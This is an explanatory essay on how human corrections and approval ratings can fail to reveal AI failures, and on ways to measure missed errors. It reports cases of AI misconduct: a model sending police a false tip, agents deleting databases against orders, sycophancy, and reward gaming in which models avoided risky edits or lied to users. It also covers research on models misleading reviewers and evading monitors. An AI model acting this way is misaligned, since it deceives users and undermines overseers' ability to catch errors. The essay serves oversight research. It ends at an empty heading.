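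People who use an AI as a chat assistant have few actions to approve or interrupt, but they can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined how users of Anthropic's Claude rated conversations with what they call disempowerment potential. In such a conversation, Claude could give the user false beliefs, make moral judgements for the user, or take over decisions that depend on the user's own values. For example, some users asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word and to tell them when to send them, and appeared to use the messages almost unchanged.

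The severe forms were rare. In a sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common of them, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. A language model also classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. In that sample, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation.

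When there were signs that the harm had already happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who seemed to have acted on Claude's moral judgements or sent its messages against their own values gave far fewer thumbs-ups than average. Some wrote things like "it wasn't me". This result is partly built into the method, because the classifier counted expressions of regret among the signs it looked for. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-ups than average, probably because they did not know it was false.

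A thumbs-down therefore comes late for harm that people come to regret, and may never come for harm they don't recognise. A company that treated a high approval rating as evidence of safety would count some of the most worrying conversations as safe.

The ratings are limited evidence of what people want. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked something other than the part that caused concern. Sharma and colleagues also could not observe how the same person would have rated a different answer. But they found the same pattern in every subject area, so it doesn't simply reflect higher ratings for personal topics than for technical ones.

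The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the study, especially from about June 2025, but the researchers could not identify the cause. One possible reason is that better models gave users fewer ordinary errors to complain about. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations a month, of which 100 are potentially disempowering and 3,000 are complaints about simple mistakes. If the mistakes disappear and users stop rating those conversations, the potentially disempowering share rises from 1% to 1.4%, although the number of such conversations is unchanged. The researchers also considered changes in who used Claude and in how willing people were to discuss personal problems.

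### How the false police tip came to light

The studies above start from what users did and then look for harm. One could instead start from known failures and check whether corrections revealed them.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Ava Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not discover the tip for more than two months. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent the tip (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

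The model was inventing its own tasks, so there was probably no user waiting for a particular result who might have noticed a problem. The police received the tip but had no obvious way to tell that it came from an AI, let alone to report it to the developer. Anderson describes a separate incident, disclosed in the same Anthropic report in October, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. The office that receives such a form may correct or ignore it, but that response stays in the office's own records.

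### Intrusions during security tests

Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test records by the time it disclosed the problem in July.

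The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, much wider search by Anthropic found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. A person reading one transcript a minute would need more than 900 years to read all 481 million.

A reviewer who read the right transcript might still not have objected. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, and attacking systems was part of the test, so a reviewer who believed the instructions would have seen the behaviour the test was meant to produce. The reviewer could recognise the failure only by knowing that the network was misconfigured, which the transcript might not have made clear.

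### What 695 public incidents record

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 incidents from two public databases by how the interaction between people and the AI failed. An incident could belong to several categories. One category covers 152 incidents in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. Another covers 60 incidents in which people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect.

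In 114 of the 152 incidents where an error went undetected, the user took part at each step, usually by receiving a single output that looked correct. By contrast, 54 of the 60 incidents where no one had time to intervene involved systems that worked more independently. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, so any correction would have come after the damage.

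The databases do not systematically record how people discovered each failure, but some of the individual accounts do.

| Failure | How people learned of it |
|---|---|
| A Deloitte report for the Australian government contained invented references and a made-up court quotation | An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication |
| An AI account answered questions on Reddit for about a week, and readers took it for a person | An engineer identified it |
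| Amazon's Alexa sent a couple's private conversation to one of the husband's employees | The employee told them |
| Replit's coding agent deleted a production database | The company's founder learned of it after the deletion |
| An OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails from a user's inbox | The user watched it happen but could not stop it from her phone |

People outside the interaction exposed the first three failures. The OpenClaw user did send several stop commands that a log could contain, but all of them came after the deletions had begun.

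The Replit case comes closest to having an earlier warning. The founder ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction before the agent deleted the database. Someone reading that session might have concluded that the agent was not following instructions reliably. But a few repeated instructions from one person would hardly be visible in a count covering thousands of users.

Complaints can also point to the wrong problem. When the AI support agent for the code editor Cursor invented a rule that customers could use only one device, customers took it for official policy. Some complained publicly or reported cancelling their subscriptions. A company that sorted complaints by topic could have filed these complaints under unpopular policies and missed the fault in its support agent.

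These cases do not show that corrections rarely work, because Wang and colleagues excluded cases that caused no actual failure or harm. They also note that failures caught inside organisations seldom become public. If an employee stops a bad action in time, the databases will usually have no record of it. Nor do the databases record how many actions the system took between the last human input and the harm, so nobody can use them to calculate whether corrections rose or fell beforehand.

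One of the older incidents shows the danger of relying on a lack of interventions. A Tesla driver had regularly used Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On his last journey, he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was engaged, despite seven visual and six audible warnings, before the car drove under a truck. A record of how seldom he took over could have looked like evidence that the system was working well, but the warnings he ignored were better evidence that nobody was supervising it.

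## What happens when the count becomes a target

Most people in the records described so far had no stake in how many corrections they made. That changes when a company trains a model to avoid corrections, judges a product by its acceptance rate or limits staff overrides. The count can then fall while failures stay the same or increase. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure used as a target tends to stop measuring what people chose it for. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the original version in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

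### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can make it fail. One of them, regressional Goodhart, can happen without bad intent, because choosing the best score on an imperfect measure also selects for luck. Suppose the retailer tries ten versions of its refund agent on 1,000 proposals each and keeps the one with the fewest overrides. If all ten are equally good and employees override 5% of proposals on average, the winner's rate will be about 3.9%. The next month, its rate will probably return to about 5%.

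Extremal Goodhart occurs when pursuing a target pushes the measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. If employees needlessly override 1% of acceptable proposals, a better agent can bring the override rate down from 8% to nearly 1%, but not much lower. A rate of 0.1% would suggest that the employees had changed how they review proposals, probably by no longer reading them.

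In causal Goodhart, the manager's own intervention breaks the link between the number of rejections and the number of mistakes. If the retailer makes employees fill in a form for every rejection, they will reject fewer proposals, but the agent will make as many mistakes as before.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from those of the person who set the target. A contractor who earns a bonus for a low override rate can approve everything. Paying for each correction instead wouldn't help, since the contractor could reword good letters. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response a cobra effect, after a story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

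The harm a target does depends partly on how large the errors in the measure can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme differences in the goal, a higher score goes with a worse result among the top scorers. Override counts may well fit the second case. Improving an agent might cut overrides by a tenth, while switching off the approval prompts cuts them to zero. A manager who rewards the largest fall in overrides will therefore tend to reward the teams that stopped checking.

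### Models trained on people's responses

Some companies now train models directly on how users respond to them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor deploys a version, converts users' reactions into rewards, trains the model to earn more of them, and runs its own tests before releasing the update. It can release a new version as often as every five hours.

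Cursor's coding model, Composer, learned two unwanted shortcuts. Cursor originally excluded cases from training if the model made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

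Both shortcuts removed likely failures from the attempts that users could judge. Suppose a model makes 80 easy edits, of which users reject 4, and 20 risky ones, of which they reject 10. Its rejection rate is 14%. If it asks questions instead of making the risky edits, the rate falls to 5%, even though the model is no better at writing code.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, because they have work to finish and will object if the model doesn't help. They also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must produce a better model. But users can object only to what they notice. Cursor caught the second shortcut through its own monitoring, and its published chart shows how often Composer made edits, which can be measured without users' complaints.

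Meta found a similar trade-off in its chat assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model partly to attract "Love" reactions, hearts that users give to about one message in 1,000. They chose hearts because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. In a live test, a moderate weight on this reward increased hearts by 9.7%, and tripling that weight increased them by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores were lower than for a version trained without the hearts, though the loss of helpfulness was small at the moderate weight. The model also began to end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

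Helpful answers generally attracted more hearts, so Han and colleagues had some reason to expect helpfulness and hearts to increase together. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains how such a correlation can fail, using answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward learned from people's ratings may favour length, and training can then produce longer answers that are no more informative.

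### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

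The new version generally did well in tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and decided to launch. The rollout finished on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version the next day.

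A count of thumbs-downs would have been a poor warning here, since a model that pleases people tends to receive fewer of them. OpenAI watched user feedback and other signals during the weekend after the launch but does not say which of them revealed the problem. It has since promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when user tests look good.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help with advice people come to regret, but it would probably help less with false beliefs they keep, as the ratings of Claude conversations suggested.

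OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode cannot show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are already overrepresented among the model's most highly rewarded answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models, and found that it arose mainly before preference training, when the models learned from large bodies of text and then from example answers. Both results can hold, because preference training can amplify a tendency that it did not create. A developer who stopped using thumbs-up data might therefore still have a sycophantic model.

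### Experiments on training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for human approval makes errors harder to catch. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people are expected to rate highly. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs after the training than before, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

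The detection rate fell in every setting. People caught about 70% of the faulty programs before the model was trained and about 52% afterwards. They spent slightly longer on each program after the training and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the drop. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that reviewers tend to write. Its training had rewarded passing two such tests.

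A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), casts serious doubt on the results on stories. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the model that assigned the rewards had not seen the stories. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They repeated only one of the three settings, without human judges. They also found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but did not rerun that experiment.

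In the corrected experiment, making a convincing argument was the easiest way for the model to earn a reward when neither it nor its judge could consult the story, but being right earned more when both could. An employee who sees only the refund agent's summary of a claim is in much the same position as the judge who couldn't consult the story. If the retailer trained the agent on that employee's approvals, it would be rewarding persuasive summaries.

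*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined this kind of situation with simulated users. In one task, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, and after training on these ratings it often claimed that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of making one, which was harder to detect.

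In another task, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change. An average correction rate would also miss the problem, because 98% of users would see nothing wrong and the other 2% would be pleased. The users were language models, and the researchers call some of the scenarios unrealistic, so the experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour but not how often it does.

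Carroll, who worked on both the critique and this experiment, distinguishes paid raters' feedback from users' feedback. The model usually has little information about individual paid raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages reveal a lot about the user, so the model can learn tricks that work on that kind of person. The retailer's agent is somewhere in between if the same few employees review all its proposals.

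### Product teams and the choice of what to show

A company can also raise its acceptance rate by changing which suggestions people see. GitHub originally trained Copilot's completion model for the highest possible acceptance rate, but explains in *The road to better completions* that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. Counting characters can reward length, however, and early versions of the new model wrote overly long completions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

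Cursor went in the other direction and taught its completion model when to stay silent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

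so the model should show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

GitHub has published similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict the next change a programmer will make. The last column below multiplies the first two changes to estimate how many suggestions users accepted, assuming the companies report relative changes.

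| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edits, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edits, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edits, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April release had the smallest rise in acceptance rate and by far the largest rise in accepted suggestions. In November, the rate rose most for Copilot, but users accepted slightly fewer suggestions than before. That is not necessarily bad, because users had complained about too many suggestions, and the later releases gave them about as many useful ones with fewer interruptions.

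Silence does little harm when a programmer can keep typing, but it would do more in a refund system, where a customer is waiting for an answer. This kind of reward would also train the refund agent to predict whether employees will approve a refund rather than whether the refund is correct. If employees approve 99% of split refunds, the agent's expected reward for proposing one is 0.74, close to the maximum.

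### Disengagement reports in California

Tests of self-driving cars have produced one of the longest public records of human corrections. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies to report each year how often their test cars disengaged, or left autonomous mode, because the technology failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. Companies had to judge for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. In its first report, Google said that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, but it reported 341 disengagements over 14 months. Drivers had taken over for safety in 69 of them, and Google's simulations suggested that the car would otherwise have hit something in 13 of those 69.

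A company could improve such a record by improving its technology, but also by testing on easier roads or counting fewer takeovers as necessary for safety. It could even tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reported 68 disengagements in about 831,000 miles in 2019 and nine in about 863,000 miles in 2022. By this measure, it had improved nearly eightfold. In October 2023, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information about them.

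The crash does not prove that Cruise's disengagement figures were wrong. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, a rare error that ordinary test driving was unlikely to reveal, and the car had no driver who could have taken over. But the figures left out a great deal of human help. That November, The New York Times reported that remote staff had intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. This help did not count as a disengagement if the car stayed in autonomous mode. Vogt had argued in 2020 that disengagement rates were a poor measure of safety.

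In 2025, the DMV proposed replacing the disengagement reports with more specific records of events such as system failures, hard braking and cars becoming stuck in traffic. A company has less room to interpret whether a car braked hard than whether safety required a driver to step in.

### Pressure on reviewers

Employers can lower an override rate by making overrides harder. Strom and colleagues tested a strict version of this in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, published in 2010. Some doctors who ordered a risky combination of an antibiotic and the blood thinner warfarin received an alert that was very hard to override. They gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% of cases in the control group. The alert prevented justified overrides as well as mistaken ones, and the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had to wait for drugs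 they needed.

Accountability can make people more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation-bias errors in a simulated task when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Requiring reasons only for overrides is different because nobody has to defend an approval. Allegheny County had a similarly one-sided rule, which required a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory flag.

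The effect of a limit on overrides depends on which corrections employees give up. In the earlier arithmetic, employees start out making 100 justified corrections and 98 unneeded ones a month, and missing 100 bad refunds. Suppose their manager tells them to halve their corrections. If they gave up the unneeded ones first, they would still miss about 100 bad refunds. If they gave up both kinds equally, they would miss about 150. The second outcome seems more likely, and employees could miss even more if they must justify each override in writing. A suspicion that two small refunds belong together is harder to document than an arithmetic error, so employees may let the more serious failures go.

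### When a falling count is real

Companies still have good reason to use corrections when they train a model. People who use a system every day find faults that its developers did not anticipate, and an agent that learns from them should need fewer corrections. Some of the best evidence comes from *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper used real coding sessions and occasional human feedback to train a critic, a model that scores an agent's attempts at a task, then tested it on SWE-bench, which uses automated tests to check repairs to real software. Among tasks where the choice could make a difference, letting the critic choose from eight attempts gave a success rate 15.9 points higher than choosing at random. The automated tests do not depend on anyone's approval, so this gain is much harder to explain as a trick than a rise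 in approval would be.

Cursor's own evidence for Composer is weaker. In a live comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The changes are encouraging but small, and both measures are probably close to what the training rewarded.

Developers can also filter unfair corrections out of the training data. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads programmers' replies to a coding assistant and records whether each programmer was satisfied and whether that judgement was fair. This could stop a model from learning to satisfy unreasonable demands, but it cannot account for faults that users did not notice and so never complained about.

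A second measure can reveal when training has gone too far. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a social chat model, using reward models to predict which replies people would prefer. For the twelfth version, the reward model based on user traffic rated the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but the one based on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. In live use, users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a large gap between the two scores, or an unusually high score, as a warning. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour instead of a single reaction, which makes it easier to see when a model has improved one kind but worsened others.

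Even researchers who want to reduce human effort need a measure of failures that nobody caught. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, used interventions by a simulated overseer to find out why small agents asked needless questions. Adjusting a model's internal activity just before it decided whether to ask removed most of the overseer's burden, while the agent kept asking the questions that were justified. They define the burden as

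B = (W + 2I)/N,

where N is the number of tasks, W the number the overseer watched and I the number of interventions. An unwatched failure adds nothing to B, so Zavattari and colleagues also report how many failures there were when the overseer watched everything.

The retailer would have the same difficulty if it trained its agent on employees' corrections. The table shows three ways monthly corrections could fall from 198 to about 149, assuming employees needlessly override 1% of acceptable proposals throughout.

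| What changed | Proposals | Corrections | Missed failures | Claims left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes half as many bad proposals | 10,000 | 149 | 50 | 0 |
| The agent's bad proposals become more convincing, and employees catch 25% instead of 50% | 10,000 | 148 | 150 | 0 |
| The agent asks a question instead of deciding a quarter of claims | 7,500 | 149 | 75 | 2,500 |

The retailer can recognise the third case from its existing records, because the number of proposals has fallen. The first two look almost identical in the log. To tell them apart, someone has to recheck a sample of the proposals employees approved against the original receipts and payment records, rather than relying on the agent's account of them.

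## Ways to make correction data informative

A company can fill the gaps in an override log in several ways. It can plant errors to measure how often employees catch a failure, recheck a random sample of approved proposals to count the failures they missed, and recheck the corrections to see how many were unneeded. It can also learn more by reading and sorting the corrections it already has.

### Planted errors at airports

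Airports have long used planted errors in routine work. Baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software shows whether it had planted one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image. The software typically inserts threat images into the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags and records every hit and miss.

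Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was luck. That is enough to compare groups. Decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, need a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 tests per screener.

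The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Across 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners whose scores on planted images were one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. But screeners found only 79% of the items on average, a lower rate than for planted images. The scores helped rank screeners but overstated how many real threats they would catch.

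One reason is that planted images can be too easy to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, divided 600 of them among 83 screeners. About one in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimated that this artificial look raised the airport's detection rate by only about one percentage point. A bigger problem was that the software often put threats into uncluttered bags and trays, where they were easy to see, whereas a terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag. Leaving out the images with uncluttered bags and trays lowered the detection rate by about ten points.

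Planted tests can also become less informative over time. Over the four years, scores rose until many screeners were close to the maximum, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. They also warn that a screener who presses the button and learns that the software planted nothing may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. An employee who flags a strange refund and learns that it wasn't a test could make the same mistake.

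### Planted errors in an AI agent's output

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, proposed doing the same with AI advice at work. They compare their drills to the fake phishing emails companies send their own staff. An investigator chooses a mistake that a competent person would avoid without AI, assesses the risk and inserts the mistake. Afterwards, the investigator repairs any harm and explains the drill to the participants. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command, the drill would run in a separate training environment. They warn that drills could damage morale, make people distrust good advice or drive them to unmonitored AI tools. They did not test the drills.

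AI companies have published tests of their automated monitors, but Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, they propose measuring the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that get past both. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors by planting failures in agents' work. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them, so reviewers could easily miss a planted flaw because they never read the transcript containing it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose results the regulator knows and the laboratory does not.

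An error planted to test how often staff correct an AI agent should look like the agent's own work. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who corrected an unfairly harsh grade less often when they thought an AI had given it than when they thought a person had. A company that planted errors under a colleague's name could therefore overestimate how often its staff correct the AI.

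The test also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend mixing planted errors with cases verified as sound. By their calculations, 100 of each can distinguish reviewers who catch half of all errors from reviewers who catch 90%, if both wrongly reject 5% of sound cases. The same test could not reliably detect a decline from 50% to 45% in the share of errors caught. Gan and Gan add that planted errors measure detection only for the kinds of error planted.

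Suppose the retailer plants 100 bad refunds and employees catch 50. The detection rate is between about 40% and 60%. If employees also caught 100 real failures that month, then by the earlier formula they missed between 67 and 150. If the detection rate is ten percentage points lower for real failures than for planted ones, the best estimate of missed failures rises from 100 to 150.

### Random audits of approved outputs

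An audit measures missed failures without using the detection rate. An auditor picks approved outputs at random and checks each against independent records. The share found to be bad estimates the share of all approvals that are bad. An audit can also find kinds of failure that the company did not expect, because nobody has to imagine a failure in advance and plant it.

An audit that finds nothing is also informative. If a share p of approvals is bad, the probability that n random approvals include no bad ones is

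(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. If 3,000 audits find no failures, the retailer can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of approvals are bad. With 9,800 approvals a month, up to about ten bad refunds could still be getting through.

Very rare failures take too many audits to rule out. Ruling out a rate above one misdirected refund in 10,000 would take 30,000 audits without a failure. Automatically checking that the account belongs to the customer would take much less work.

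The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they see. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. The bound is meaningless for failures they cannot recognise, so an auditor looking for split refunds needs to see the customer's other payments. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summaries of its work with its raw action logs, which would expose any misreporting.

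A company may prefer to audit the approvals that look most suspicious, because it will find more failures per hour. It can also audit a random sample, but it should record the two samples separately. Only the random sample can be used to estimate how many failures are among the approvals that nobody suspected.

### Two independent reviewers

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate how many errors two reviewers both missed. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes the version for proofreaders to the mathematician George Pólya:

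total errors ≈ first count × second count ÷ overlap.

If the second reviewer catches 60% of all errors, that reviewer should also catch about 60% of the errors the first reviewer found. The share of the first reviewer's errors that the second also catches is therefore an estimate of the second reviewer's detection rate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the use of this method in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects each inspector found as one catch. It also gives Chapman's version of the formula, which works better with small numbers. Chapman's version adds one to each reviewer's error count and to the number of errors both found, then subtracts one from the result.

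The counts should include only real errors. An unneeded correction lengthens one reviewer's list but is less likely to appear on the other's, which inflates the estimate. If one reviewer's list is complete and correct and a quarter of the other's entries are false, the formula overestimates the total by a third.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands can be used to test the method, because the true number of dangerous commands was 1,053. Anthropic did not make this calculation, but it published the necessary counts:

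| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Testers approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The formula gives 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or about 978 dangerous commands. The testers and the classifier together caught 943, so the estimate implies that neither caught the remaining 35. They actually missed 110, more than three times as many. Chapman's version gives the same result.

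The estimate is too low because the testers and the classifier tended to miss some of the same commands, which therefore seldom entered any of the three counts. The formula assumes that testers were equally likely to refuse a command whether or not the classifier blocked it, but they refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

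The error can be much larger when reviewers rarely catch one kind of failure. In an earlier example, the agent made 150 arithmetic errors, of which employees caught 80%, and 50 split refunds, of which they caught 1%. If two employees with these detection rates reviewed every proposal independently, each would catch about 120 failures, and about 96 of these would be the same. The formula would give a total of 151 failures, with about 6 missed by both employees, when the true numbers would be 200 and 55. The estimated total would leave out nearly all the split refunds.

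When reviewers see the same information, the estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. A company can reduce their shared blind spots by giving one reviewer different evidence, such as the payment records. If the two then specialise in different errors, they will overlap less and the estimate will be too high, though overestimating is the more cautious mistake. Either way, the software has to record each reviewer's decisions separately. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) argues that knowing which defects two inspectors both found should give a more precise defect rate than knowing only how many each found.

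### Reading the corrections

Like Partners HealthCare (now Mass General Brigham), Vanderbilt University Medical Center reads its override comments every working day. Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022) report in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* that the two organizations received 623,270 comments between January 2019 and June 2022, about 500 a day. Users commented on only 1% to 2% of alerts. They could also click a smiling, neutral or frowning face on an alert and write a message, which went to the maintenance team immediately.

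These messages exposed one serious mistake within minutes. To take a screenshot, someone had changed an alert about a group of antidepressants so that it appeared for every adult, and the change accidentally went live. Clinicians complained as soon as their clinics opened, and the team fixed the alert within four hours. By then it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters, compared with one or two a day after the fix.

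In another case, a doctor overrode a warning that a surgical patient had not received a beta blocker, and commented that the patient had received one. The team found that carvedilol was missing from the software's list of beta blockers, the same omission that Partners had once found in a different alert. Adding carvedilol cut the number of warnings by 97%.

Many comments don't report a fault. Rubins and colleagues sorted a random sample of 200 comments and messages. In 19% the user thought the alert had fired inappropriately, and in 14% it had reached the wrong person. Another 22% explained why the patient was an exception, and 5% expressed appreciation. The researchers chose their cases as illustrations and did not count the faults that nobody mentioned, so the study can't show what share of faults the comments reveal.

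A language model can reduce how much people have to read by summarising comments. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, had GPT-4 and two physicians separately summarise 3,919 comments on eight of Vanderbilt's alerts. Five experts rated the summaries without knowing their source. The model's summaries scored 3.4 out of 5 for completeness and the physicians' scored 2.7. Both scored 4.5 for accuracy, and the experts found no invented reasons in the model's summaries.

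A score of 3.4 is still close to neutral on whether the summary covered everything important. The study used a random sample of at most 500 comments per alert. If an alert had 5,000 comments and only one described a dangerous fault, that comment would have had a 10% chance of being included. Liu and colleagues asked the model for the main reasons behind the overrides, which favours common complaints. A company looking for hidden failures should have the model read every comment and separately list any problem not reported before. The study did not test whether the summaries helped anyone find a fault.

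### Sorting corrections by kind, reviewer and task

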